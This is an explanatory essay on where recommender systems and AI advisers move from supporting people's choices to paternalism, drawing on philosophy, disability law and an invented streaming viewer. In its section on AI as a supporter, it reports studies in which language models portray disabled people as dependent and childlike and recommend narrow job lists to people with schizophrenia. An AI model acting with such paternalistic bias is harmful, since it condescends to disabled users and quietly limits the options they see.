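# Machine recommendations and human choice: where support ends and paternalism begins

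## What do support, paternalism and recommendation mean?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a larger set a person sees, and in what order. Such systems rank films, select adverts and suggest purchases, and conversational assistants now do something similar when they give advice. Most recommender systems estimate what a person wants from the past behaviour of that person and of others with similar habits. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) quotes a 2015 figure that Netflix's recommender influenced the choice behind about 80% of the hours streamed.

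A machine recommendation can leave a decision with the person it affects or take it away from them. Philosophers have long called interference for a person's own good "paternalism". Disability lawyers distinguish supported from substitute decision making. Neither group developed its terms for machine recommendations such as film rankings, so the terms need some adapting.

### One evening

Maya, an invented viewer, opens a streaming service at 22:30. She means to watch one episode and go to bed. The service ranks a thriller first and she presses play. When the episode ends, a countdown runs for five seconds and the next episode starts by itself. An advert for a sleep aid follows.

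Maya's service is fictional, but its ranking is typical of real ones. Netflix tells customers that the signals it uses include viewing history, the tastes of similar members, the time of day and the device. It places the most strongly recommended titles at the top of the page and at the start of each row. A few thrillers watched last month and a late hour could be enough to produce the screen Maya sees.

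The ranking mostly helped Maya choose, since nobody reads a whole catalogue at 22:30. The order of the titles certainly tilted her choice, but she still made one, and she could have scrolled past the thriller or searched for something else. Playing the second episode was closer to choosing for her, because she did nothing and the company had arranged in advance that doing nothing would count as carrying on. The advert differs from both because it answered no question of hers and she was free to ignore it, though the company may have timed it using what it knew about her nights.

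The automatic start matters more than might be expected from a five-second countdown. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 Netflix users, half of whom switched autoplay off. Switching it off cut viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes, while the gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* quotes the view that the countdown hardly gives viewers time to revisit what they came for. The participants were all moderate to heavy viewers, and the drop in viewing doesn't prove that their viewing improved. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that Maya would have picked the second episode anyway.

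### The working vocabulary

In supported decision making, others help a person understand, weigh and express a decision that remains the person's own. In substitute decision making, someone else decides on the person's behalf. The terms come from disability law, where the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), insists that support should never amount to substitution. A friend who tells Maya that every episode of the thriller ends on a cliffhanger, and asks when she has to get up, is supporting her. A friend who takes the remote and puts on a documentary has substituted his decision for hers, even if she ends up loving the documentary.

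The EU's Digital Services Act, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines a recommender system broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or determine its order and prominence, including in search results. This definition covers only online platforms, while the everyday term also includes the home page of a streaming service.

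Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. *Chapter I General provisions* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists personal preferences and interests among the things profiling may predict. Ranking a thriller first because of Maya's viewing history fits that description. The advert for sleep aids also fits if the company picked Maya because she has watched past midnight all week, but showing it to everyone who watches after eleven requires no profile.

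A default is what happens if the person does nothing. Autoplay makes the next episode the default. If the service instead stopped after each episode and waited, Maya would have the same options, but the result would be different if she did nothing. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, makes this point about workers whose employers automatically enrol them in a savings plan. The outcome changes although the workers need not do anything differently, because automatic enrolment works through its effect on passive people.

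Consent is permission that makes acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The GDPR sets a demanding standard for consent to the use of personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The rule covers data rather than episodes, but Maya would not have met its standard by watching a countdown run out, because she made no statement and took no action.

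Autonomy is harder to define. In a thin sense, it means making one's own choices without interference. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also describes a thicker sense, which concerns how people relate to their own goals and values and whether they have reflected on them. Maya was autonomous in the thin sense all evening, since nobody stopped her from pressing anything. Whether she was autonomous in the thicker sense depends on what she wanted from the evening.

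### Three meanings of "what Maya wants"

An inferred preference is a machine's estimate of what someone wants, based on their behaviour or that of similar people. Economists and computer scientists often call this "revealed" preference. The estimate comes from engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time and likes. By midnight Maya has finished two episodes of a thriller, and the natural inference is that she wants a third.

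A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. At 22:30, Maya would have said she wanted to watch one episode. A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their goals and values. Maya's include sleep, tomorrow's work and how she likes to spend her evenings. Her reflective preference need not be the more virtuous one, since she might decide that a good thriller is worth being tired the next morning.

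Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish reflective preferences from stated ones because people often cannot state a reflective preference when asked. People form such a preference as they notice what they have been watching and ask themselves whether they like the pattern. When Maya says "one episode", she may be giving a considered view or repeating what she says every night.

Researchers can compare inferred and stated preferences in the same person. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, and the behavioural measure was the number of posts they engaged with. They also divided ten coins among types of content, giving more to what they wanted to see more of. Participants showed a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one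 coin or none. One minute is a small sample of behaviour, and participants lost nothing by spending imaginary coins, so the design is better at showing that the two measures can disagree than at showing which is right.

What people say can carry information that their records lack. Chen and colleagues used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Those expectations correlated 0.69 with the members' later ratings, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained themselves. But members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, whereas a service can record behaviour without asking. Netflix invites new members to pick a few titles they like, but what they watch later supersedes those picks. Netflix also describes its ranking both as estimating what a member will enjoy and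 as predicting what the member is most likely to watch. For Maya at 23:15, the title she would enjoy and the one she is most likely to watch could be different.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of crisps at a party to show how what people consume can differ from what they want. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills it, while the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The paper's model splits a viewer into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, there is a probability p that the item draws in the impulsive self, in which case the viewer keeps watching. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides, and it stays only while it still benefits from watching, which remains true after each item with probability q.

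If the forward-looking self expects enough from the evening to start watching, these rules give an average session of 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) episodes. The forward-looking self values only the 1/(1 − q) part. The average is three episodes both when q is two thirds and p is zero and when q and p are both one half, but all three are wanted in the first case and one is unwanted in the second. A company that records only the length of sessions cannot tell these viewers apart, even if it wants to please both. The model assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the right standard, and someone who thinks that impulses are also part of what a person wants would count the unwanted episode differently.

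### Paternalism and its varieties

Suppose that Maya's service did something else at 23:15: it locked her account until morning, without asking, because its designers believed that she would be better off asleep. This is a plain case of paternalism. On Dworkin's analysis, one party acts paternalistically towards another when three things hold:

- the act (or omission) interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
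- the person has not consented to it;
- the party acts only because it believes that the act will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

A company can act without a person's consent even if it doesn't act against her will. If she doesn't know that anything is happening, she has neither agreed nor refused, so the consent condition is still met. The motive condition excludes autoplay if the company runs it to increase viewing hours. The company is then not acting for Maya's good, so autoplay is not paternalistic on this analysis, whatever else may be wrong with it. The consent condition would exclude the 23:15 lock if Maya had set it up herself earlier, when she was thinking clearly, because the company would only be carrying out her instructions. Philosophers dispute exactly what each of the three conditions covers, especially interference.

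Many writers on paternalism consider only the state. Dworkin calls paternalism "narrow" when the term covers only state coercion, and "broad" when it also covers hospitals, companies and individuals. A streaming service can be paternalistic only in the broad sense.

The distinction between soft and hard paternalism goes back to an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which someone sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the onlooker should warn him and then let him go, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and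 anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that keeps them from fully using their ability to reflect. That phrase also fits Maya at 23:15, faced with a cliffhanger.

Soft paternalism, a term that the philosopher Joel Feinberg used, permits interference when a person may not be acting voluntarily or with knowledge of the facts. Others may find out whether this is so and inform the person, but they must respect a choice once it is voluntary. A hard paternalist holds that interference is sometimes permissible even then, and would sometimes stop the man who knows that the bridge is rotten from crossing it. A soft paternalist could accept a message asking Maya whether she is still watching, but only a hard paternalist could accept a lock that ignores her answer.

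Sunstein uses "hard" and "soft" differently, to describe how large a burden an intervention places on the chooser. Prison and large fines are at the hard end of his scale, and warnings and defaults are at the soft end. The two usages can conflict. Feinberg counts dragging a man off a bridge to find out whether he knows its condition as soft paternalism, but physical force belongs near the hard end of Sunstein's scale.

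Means paternalism accepts a person's goals and corrects how they pursue them, whereas ends paternalism replaces the goals. Sunstein's model for means paternalism is the satnav, which suggests a route to a place the driver has already chosen. If Maya wants to be rested, stopping her thriller after one episode is means paternalism. Pushing documentaries on her in the belief that thrillers are a waste of a life is ends paternalism. The distinction is less clear when a person's wishes change over time. If Maya wants to watch only one episode at 22:30 but wants another at 23:15, stopping the thriller serves her earlier wish and frustrates her later one. Sunstein thinks it best to ask what serves the person's welfare over the whole period, rather than force such cases into either category.

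### Nudges, and two separate questions

In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any feature of the way options are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. This is now the standard definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. They call the way options are presented the "choice architecture", which includes the order of the options, their descriptions and the default. Sunstein's later essay *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* divides nudges into educative ones, such as labels and reminders, and architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment. A line on Maya's screen reading "this episode ends at 00:05" would be educative, while a default that stops the thriller after each episode would be architectural.

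Autoplay also fits the literal definition of a nudge, because it shifts behaviour predictably and leaves every option open. Sunstein adds that nudges should make people better off as they themselves judge it. Autoplay could meet this standard for a viewer who likes to fall asleep to an old comedy and fail it for Maya. Sunstein also points out that people sometimes prefer not to choose, and that following this preference respects their agency. If Maya tells the service to put on anything under half an hour, the service picks the title, but she has decided to let it.

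None of these definitions settles whether anyone acted wrongly. Dworkin recommends trying to define paternalism without building in a judgment about whether it is justified. Two people can then agree that the 23:15 lock is paternalistic and still argue about whether a company may impose it. One of them might defend the lock for a child's account and reject it for Maya's. An act that is not paternalistic may also be wrong. Autoplay designed to sell viewing hours is not paternalistic, because it is not meant to benefit the viewer, but it could still be manipulation, meaning influence that gets round a person's reasoning instead of engaging it.

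## What makes help with a decision count as support?

Disability lawyers distinguished supported from substitute decision making in response to guardianship, in which a court or official transfers a person's power to make legally binding decisions to someone else. A person under guardianship may lose the power to marry, vote, manage money or refuse treatment. The lawyers had parents, nurses and social workers in mind, but much of what they require of a helper can also apply to a system that recommends things, such as a streaming service.

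### Guardianship and Article 12

International bodies long treated guardianship as a protection. A 1971 UN declaration presented it as a right of people with intellectual disabilities, and the 1991 UN principles on mental illness added a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a legal commentary, quotes a critical description of this approach as "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss". The safeguards made it harder to take someone's decisions away wrongly, but they didn't help anyone decide.

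Under Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. States must also provide safeguards to ensure that any such measure respects the person's "rights, will and preferences" and is free of conflict of interest and undue influence.

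The article does not state whether anyone may ever decide for a disabled person. Canada had proposed that an independent authority could appoint a representative for someone unable to exercise legal capacity even with support, and a coalition of disability organisations opposed this. The chair of the negotiations asked the coalition whether "100 per cent support" was simply substitution. Its representative replied that a need for 100 per cent support would become 99 per cent, then 98, and so on. The reply expressed a hope that people would come to need less support, but it did not settle who decides for someone who needs 100 per cent support now. The delegates agreed on wording that each side could interpret in its own way. Several states, including Canada and Australia, then declared that they understood it to permit substitution.

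In its 2014 General Comment No. 1, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguished legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, the decision-making skills that vary from person to person. The Committee holds that weak skills are a reason to offer more support and never a reason to remove legal capacity. Support can be a bank leaflet in plain language, an interpreter, a plan written in advance, or a trusted person chosen by the disabled person. The disabled person may refuse support, and may end or change the support relationship at any time. A state that offers all this but also keeps guardianship still falls short of the Committee's standard.

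When significant efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, the Committee replaces the old question of what would be in the person's best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Someone choosing a care home for a woman who no longer communicates would then ask how she used to live and what she couldn't stand, rather than simply pick the safest home. *Article 12 CRPD* reports that many writers count such decisions as support, while others think they are substitution on any ordinary reading. The doubters have a point, since a woman who recovered would hardly say that she had chosen the home herself. Admitting that the helper decided also has a practical benefit, because the helper then owes her legal duties.

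A person's will can also conflict with her preferences, as when Maya plans to watch one episode and then wants another. The psychiatrist George Szmukler takes a person's will to be her deep and fairly stable values, and a preference to be a present inclination. He argues that serving the will against a present preference need not be substitution. For example, a person with severe anorexia may not want to eat and yet want to live. The legal scholars Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake propose that, when in doubt, others should assume that a person intends what she does. They have good reason to be cautious, because a helper who may overrule what someone says today in the name of her authentic self also gets to decide which self is authentic. But their rule suits people whose actions others tend to dismiss as meaningless. A streaming company that adopted it would treat every minute Maya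 watched as intended.

### The dispute over substitution as a last resort

By 2018 no state had entirely abolished substitute decision making. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 still allows others to act in a person's best interests if the person lacks capacity for a particular decision. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed.

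In English law, therefore, support mainly helps a person reach the threshold of capacity, whereas under the Convention it helps them express a will that counts whether or not they reach it. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (Craigie, Alley and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 guidance documents and found that most treat support as English law does. It also cites a review of the Act, which found that the support it requires was "rare in practice". Allowing others to decide for a person only as a last resort is a weak safeguard if little support is tried first.

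The Committee objects to the English kind of test because it falls mainly on disabled people and claims to look inside their minds. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2023) defend the test in *Mental capacity*, answering that assessors do not claim to measure anything and must give reasons that others can challenge. They argue that courts need some such concept to know when to hold a person to a contract or accept a refusal of life-saving treatment, and that without it people would just disagree about what someone's will and preferences were instead. They also think the Committee has softened, because it later recommended that Australia follow a law reform report which accepts tests of decision-making ability under certain safeguards. Their argument is strongest for life-saving treatment, where a doctor has to know whether a "no" is final. It is much weaker for everyday choices, where little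 goes wrong if others go along with what a person appears to want.

Some researchers reject the sharp division between support and substitution. Craigie and colleagues describe work for an Australian royal commission in which Bigby and others place the two on a spectrum. On this view, some decisions made by someone else still count as support, as long as the individual's stated or perceived will and preferences remain central.

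In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave expressed wishes a new legal role. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), the court held that people who lack the capacity to decide about their home and care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of liberty. Enfield Council's *Snapshot Guidance for Practitioners* explains that the case concerned consent through the expression of wishes and feelings. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland's *Supreme Court decision brings the end of Cheshire West with immediate effect* (2026) welcomes the judgment and describes capacity as a spectrum. Three charities that took part in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports. The ruling gives people's wishes more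 weight, but the charities' alarm makes sense because someone who has consented is not legally deprived of liberty and so may lose the independent checks that apply to people who are. It therefore matters a great deal who interprets the person's wishes.

### Prosthesis or partner

Kristina Chew has written about the difficulty of representing her autistic son Charlie, who speaks very little. She may misread him, he may be unable to correct her, and this tempts her to substitute her own voice for his. In 2009 the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that a supporter can resist this temptation by acting like a prosthesis. An artificial leg does part of the walking, but the wearer decides where to go. A supporter can likewise do part of a person's thinking and leave the conclusions to them. Such a supporter keeps their own personality out of the result and has no personal stake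 in the role.

In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard doubt that a supporter can or should work like a prosthesis, as Silvers and Francis propose. Silvers and Francis themselves want supporters to explore alternatives energetically when an idea proves unworkable, which takes imagination and judgment that a prosthesis lacks. Most people also reach decisions by talking to others, so it seems odd to expect disabled people to decide more independently. Some would rather have help from a friend whom they trust because she is personally invested. McCarthy and Howard suggest comparing a supporter to an octopus's arm instead, which explores with some discretion while the animal's brain coordinates.

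A supporter with that much freedom needs limits, and McCarthy and Howard take theirs from the political idea of non-domination. One person dominates another by having the power to redirect decisions that are rightly the other's, without having to answer to that person's concerns and values. The power is enough, even if its holder never uses it. To prevent this, they set five conditions:

- the supporter can publicly justify the decision in terms of the person's own outlook;
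- the person has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's authority;
- nobody could interpret the person as contesting;
- the person has periodic opportunities to reaffirm the supporter;
- the person can refuse a particular supporter without giving reasons.

A person's outlook, or "evaluative perspective", here means their stable attachments, interests and dislikes, whether or not they have ever reflected on them. The justification condition is aimed at rulings such as *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007), in which a US appeals court held that decisions about surgery for patients who had never had legal capacity should follow a good-faith view of their best interests, although the patients had expressed clear wishes.

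McCarthy and Howard distinguish a supporter who interprets someone's outlook from a proxy who guesses what she would have chosen, because the supporter must ask her, defend the answer in front of others and accept challenges. This distinction is more convincing for people who can object in a way that others recognise. For the rest, the scheme relies on doctors, advocates and social workers to notice problems, but McCarthy and Howard say these people should generally defer to the supporter if a disagreement cannot be resolved.

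### Maya's service as a supporter

Offering Maya the thriller has a reasonable justification. She finished several like it last month, and a steady taste for thrillers is part of her outlook even if she has never thought about it. But McCarthy and Howard want deliberation to start from that outlook, not just use it to choose among options picked on other grounds. A ranking that sorted the company's own priority titles by Maya's taste would not meet that standard. The countdown is harder to justify, because if every viewer gets the same five seconds, nothing about Maya explains them. Somebody also has to give the justification. A caption such as "because you watched" would show her what the ranking drew on, but not why last month's viewing should determine tonight's.

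She can easily contest the thriller by scrolling past it. The second episode is harder to contest because she has five seconds and her mind is on the cliffhanger. To contest the supporter's authority, she would have to tell the company that she doesn't want its software arranging her screen at all, and whether she can do that depends on the settings the company offers.

Maya doesn't seem to object when the next episode starts, but McCarthy and Howard count silence only after someone has actually invited an objection, and a countdown does that poorly. It is also unclear what an objection would look like, since Maya might sigh, check the time and keep watching. A nurse at a bedside could notice that and ask her about it, while the service would record another 50 minutes of viewing.

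The service also never asks Maya to confirm that she still wants a machine to choose what she sees. If her subscription renews automatically each month, continuing is the default there too. A message asking whether she is still watching only checks that she is awake. The company could easily meet this condition by asking her twice a year whether it should keep ranking titles from her viewing history.

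The condition that a person can refuse help without giving reasons is harder to meet than it looks. A patient who rejects a supporter keeps the right to treatment. Maya can presumably cancel without explaining herself, but she would lose the films along with the ranking.

The comparison is imperfect because Maya has full capacity and the stakes are far lower than in surgery. Even at 23:15 she can understand that another episode will leave her tired, weigh that and say what she wants. A supporter interprets Charlie's wishes because there may be no other way to learn them, whereas Maya's service could ask her. The Committee allows interpretation only where finding out what a person wants is impracticable, but the service starts with it. Asking does have limits, and the MovieLens members who ignored nearly every prompt would not have wanted more. Maya's capacity makes a bad recommendation less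 dangerous, but it also removes the best justification for guessing what she wants.

The company's commercial interest is the more serious problem. McCarthy and Howard welcome a supporter who is personally invested in the patient's life, but the company is invested in subscriptions, viewing hours or advertising. Its interests overlap with Maya's up to a point, because a disappointed customer may leave, but the company still resembles a care-home owner who helps a resident decide whether to move out. None of the five conditions excludes that owner, so a service could meet all of them and still have the conflict of interest that Article 12 requires states to guard against.

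### Undue influence

Every supporter influences the person they support. The Committee calls influence undue when the relationship shows signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. It also says that protection against undue influence must leave people free to take risks and make mistakes. This standard is difficult to apply because a person under undue influence may sincerely say she is content, and a protector who believes her will leave her under that influence. Courts in some countries can later cancel a contract or gift made under undue influence, but usually only if someone complains.

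Lawmakers have therefore tried to involve other people earlier. The Committee wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter who departs from the person's wishes. In British Columbia, a person can appoint someone to monitor their representative, and under Irish law, officials can investigate complaints. These measures are lighter than the court reviews that accompany guardianship, which cost money and intrude on private life.

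Nobody knows how often human supporters abuse their position. *Article 12 CRPD* describes a literature review by Kohn and Blumenthal, who found little data on how many people use supported decision making, who their supporters are or how the decisions turn out. They could not yet rule out that the practice disempowers people by making undue influence easier. A later, more favourable review by Davidson and others found some evidence of gains in confidence, decision-making skills and sense of control. It also found that success depended heavily on how supporters listened and presented choices and information. Evidence on the effects of guardianship is just as scarce, so these gaps are not a reason to return to it. If presentation matters this much with human supporters, it is unlikely to matter less when software presents the choices.

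### AI as a supporter

Software could be a good supporter in some respects. It is available at any hour and does not lose patience, and a person can close it without giving reasons. Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026) suggests that AI could simplify medical records, turn text into pictures, give directions and support decision making for people with intellectual disabilities. In *Mind, machine, and the law*, Bariffi (2026) considers devices that read brain signals and AI systems that infer mental states from signals or behaviour. He thinks they could help people communicate but warns that they could also revive the paternalism of earlier medicine unless designers build in informed consent and supported decision making. Such a device might finally let someone like Charlie express his wishes, or it might misread him, the same problem that arose with his mother. Bariffi makes a legal argument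 and Special Olympics lists possibilities. Neither reports a trial in which disabled people made real decisions with an AI supporter, so the benefits remain conjecture.

There is more evidence about the assumptions such a supporter might start from. In *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 25,000 short stories about everyday situations, such as crossing a street or going to a shop (Disability Scoop, *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*). Half the stories featured a person with an intellectual disability, and half a person with no stated diagnosis. All five models tended to portray the disabled characters as more dependent and childlike, more closely supervised and less involved in decisions. When the prompt gave no age, the models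 also made the disabled characters younger.

In some comparisons, the stories about disabled people were over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone. A ratio that large probably partly reflects how rare the tone is in stories about other adults. GPT-4-Turbo was one of the five models that wrote the stories, and it also judged all of them, so its assumptions could have affected both the writing and the judging. The results also may not carry over to advice, since a model that writes a condescending story might still explain a tenancy agreement well to a disabled tenant.

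*Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, by Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues, examines a case closer to actual support. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, to recommend jobs for people with schizophrenia and related conditions. The models mostly suggested a narrow range of occupations, with stock advice about adjusting the workplace. Lange and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate what people with severe mental illness can do, and they found similar tendencies outside psychiatry in control tests. Such recommendations would fail McCarthy and Howard's justification condition because they rest on a diagnosis rather than the outlook of the person asking. They would also be hard to contest, since an applicant who sees only the short list cannot know which jobs the model left out.

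## When does a recommendation become paternalistic?

A company might design its job recommender to spare an applicant stress by leaving demanding posts off his list. Another company's recommender might leave off the same posts because its training data rarely connect them with his diagnosis. The applicant sees the same list either way, but only the first company looks paternalistic. Dworkin's definition explains why, since it requires interference, a lack of consent and the aim of doing the person good. He had people and governments in mind, and all three conditions are harder to apply to software.

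### Does ranking interfere if everything stays available?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin calls interference the trickiest of his conditions for paternalism. Lies and threats of force clearly interfere, as does withholding information a person has a right to. He is less sure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. He also doubts that a father interferes with a spendthrift child when he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage, since the child had no legal claim to the money.

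Ranking interferes very little with a search for a known title and rather more with browsing, which is what Maya does at 22:30. It seems milder than hiding pills because she can still reach any title by typing its name, but she can only type the names of titles she knows. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, makes a similar point about search engines, whose users are free to look through hundreds of thousands of results but will probably visit only those on the first page or two. Likewise, hardly anyone will find a film in four-hundredth place unless they already want it.

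A service could go further and hide thrillers from Maya altogether. She has no claim to any particular film, so a company that lets a licence lapse does not interfere with her, much as the father does not interfere with his child. But if she searches for a thriller that the company offers and gets no results, the company has misled her, which comes close to Dworkin's clear case of lying.

Dworkin's condition covers autonomy as well as liberty, so an influence could interfere with a person's autonomy even if it left every option open. Under one possible test he discusses, an influence limits a person's autonomy if she would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop working. Maya would probably not mind learning that the thriller came first because she had finished similar ones, but she might scroll past it if she learned that a studio had paid for the position.

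This test is good at identifying hidden influence, but it misses influence that people can see, such as autoplay. Maya can see exactly what the countdown does, and she may resent it, yet it still works on her. Other defaults also keep working after they are disclosed. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default was just as effective when people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work.

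### Do terms of service count as consent?

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why acting with someone's consent is not paternalistic. If a customer agrees to something, her own judgment authorises it, so the company is not substituting its judgment for hers. Cholbi requires only that the consent be minimally rational. Accepting terms of service might meet that standard for features every new customer expects, such as a home page arranged to their taste.

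Maya's acceptance of the terms is a poor basis for anything she would not expect. Suppose that a clause deep in the terms lets the company adjust its pages "in the interests of members' wellbeing". Maya has formed no judgment about whether the company may hide thrillers after eleven, so the company cannot rely on her judgment to justify doing so. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, take a similar view of online contracts in general. They argue that people rarely know the details of what they sign, which undermines the legitimacy of some of these agreements but not all of them.

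Cholbi points out that even when real consent answers the charge of paternalism, a charge of deception or manipulation can remain. The philosopher Shane Ryan doubts that consent always rules out paternalism. He imagines a Victorian wife who has absorbed the sexist norms of her time and wants her husband to make her important decisions. Ryan thinks the husband still acts paternalistically, and Rubel and colleagues agree. If someone lets a service pick her films, the example gives little reason to call the service paternalistic, since she can take the choice back on any evening.

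### Whose motive counts when software acts?

The motive behind a recommendation could belong to the company, its employees or the software. In a discussion of manipulation in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) finds problems with each possibility. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence of their intentions. Each employee may have intended only to slightly improve some measure of use. Attributing intentions to an algorithm is highly controversial.

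These problems also affect paternalism, though less severely, because companies like to take credit for protecting their customers. In April 2019, Facebook announced a measure called Click-Gap, which compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with the traffic it gets from the rest of the internet. Facebook then lowered the ranking of posts from sites with a large gap, on the theory that these sites owed their success to its news feed rather than a wider reputation. Adam Mosseri, the executive in charge of the feed, described the measure as part of an effort to make users better informed, an unusually plain statement of a benevolent motive for a company.

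Rubel and colleagues call Click-Gap paternalistic partly because of that motive. But they also say Facebook was responding to pressure from governments and the public, which fits badly with their requirement that a paternalist act "just because" the person may benefit. Dworkin's definition contains the word "only", and he wonders whether such a condition is too strong. Taken literally, the condition would exclude almost everything a company does, since companies rarely keep a feature for long if it loses money.

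It may be more practical to ask what would have made the company drop the feature. Suppose a streaming service sends bedtime reminders. If it would keep them even if they reduced viewing, but drop them if they didn't help customers sleep better, then concern for customers explains the reminders. The company's own experiments might answer this question, though outsiders seldom see them. The reminders can be paternalistic even if nobody at the company thinks of them that way. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without realising it.

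### Shiffrin and Quong

Some philosophers define paternalism less by interference than by an attitude towards the other person's judgment. For Seana Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment for someone else's, on a matter within that person's control, because she thinks hers is better. She need not be trying to benefit the person. For Jonathan Quong, a paternalist does aim to benefit the person, and acts on a negative judgment of the person's ability to pursue their own good. Neither account requires interference with liberty.

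The two accounts can conflict. Suppose Maya's service stops her thriller at midnight because its managers believe she underestimates how irritable she will be with her colleagues the next day. This is paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, because Maya's evening is hers to plan, but not on Quong's, because the managers are acting to benefit her colleagues.

Dworkin's account differs from Quong's, and probably from Shiffrin's, on a case that Rubel and colleagues discuss. Molly's friend Ray gets distracted when he cooks and has no smoke alarm. She expects that he would agree to get one but never do it, and that he would refuse if she offered to buy it. She buys one anyway, thinking he will install it once he has it. Ray can still leave it in the box, so Dworkin's interference condition is not met. But Molly acts for Ray's good because she doubts that he will look after himself, which makes her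 a paternalist on Quong's account. She is probably one on Shiffrin's account too, since the safety of Ray's kitchen is mainly his business.

A streaming company might notice that Maya often watches past midnight and switch off autoplay on her account, expecting that she would approve but would never open the settings herself. She can switch it back on, so she loses no options. If she found out, she might be grateful and a little insulted. Shiffrin and Quong can explain the insult, whereas Dworkin would have to show that the company had interfered with her.

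Their accounts also face a difficulty. If Maya regrets most of her late nights, a company that doubts her self-control at 23:15 is right, and it's hard to see how acting on a true belief could wrong her just because the belief is unflattering. Cholbi replies that respect for people requires deferring to them even when they choose badly. This is a reasonable answer, but it places the wrong in the failure to defer rather than in the low opinion.

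A company can use ordinary ranking to help people through a long catalogue without doubting their judgment, but it would be doubting them if it ignored what they said they wanted because it thought it knew their tastes better. It might also be wrong about their tastes, since the MovieLens members predicted their own ratings better than the site did.

Cholbi also ranks paternalistic acts by seriousness. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who tries to keep her adult son from drinking. She could keep alcohol and its appeal out of his sight, exaggerate its dangers, or, once he has decided not to drink, conceal an invitation from a heavy-drinking friend. Cholbi thinks concealing the invitation is the least serious, because it serves a goal the son has already set. Exaggerating the dangers is worse because it distorts how he weighs his options. By the same reasoning, keeping alcohol out of sight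 is worse still, because he never gets to consider drinking as an option.

If Maya has firmly decided to go to bed, locking her account at 23:15 would therefore be less serious than never showing her thrillers, although the lock would annoy her far more. This seems right, and the annoyance has some value, because it makes her notice that there is something to complain about.

### The dispute over nudges

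The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), argue that a nudge can be paternalistic even though it leaves people free to choose. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives workers a new option, but one who uses a default to exploit their inertia leaves their options unchanged and reduces their control over their own deliberation.

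Hausman and Welch think undermining people's control over their deliberation can be worse than open constraint. They imagine subliminal television messages that succeed in getting viewers to brush their teeth. A driver who reluctantly obeys a seat-belt law has still made a choice, but a viewer who brushes his teeth because of the message has not. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty in a broad sense as coercion.

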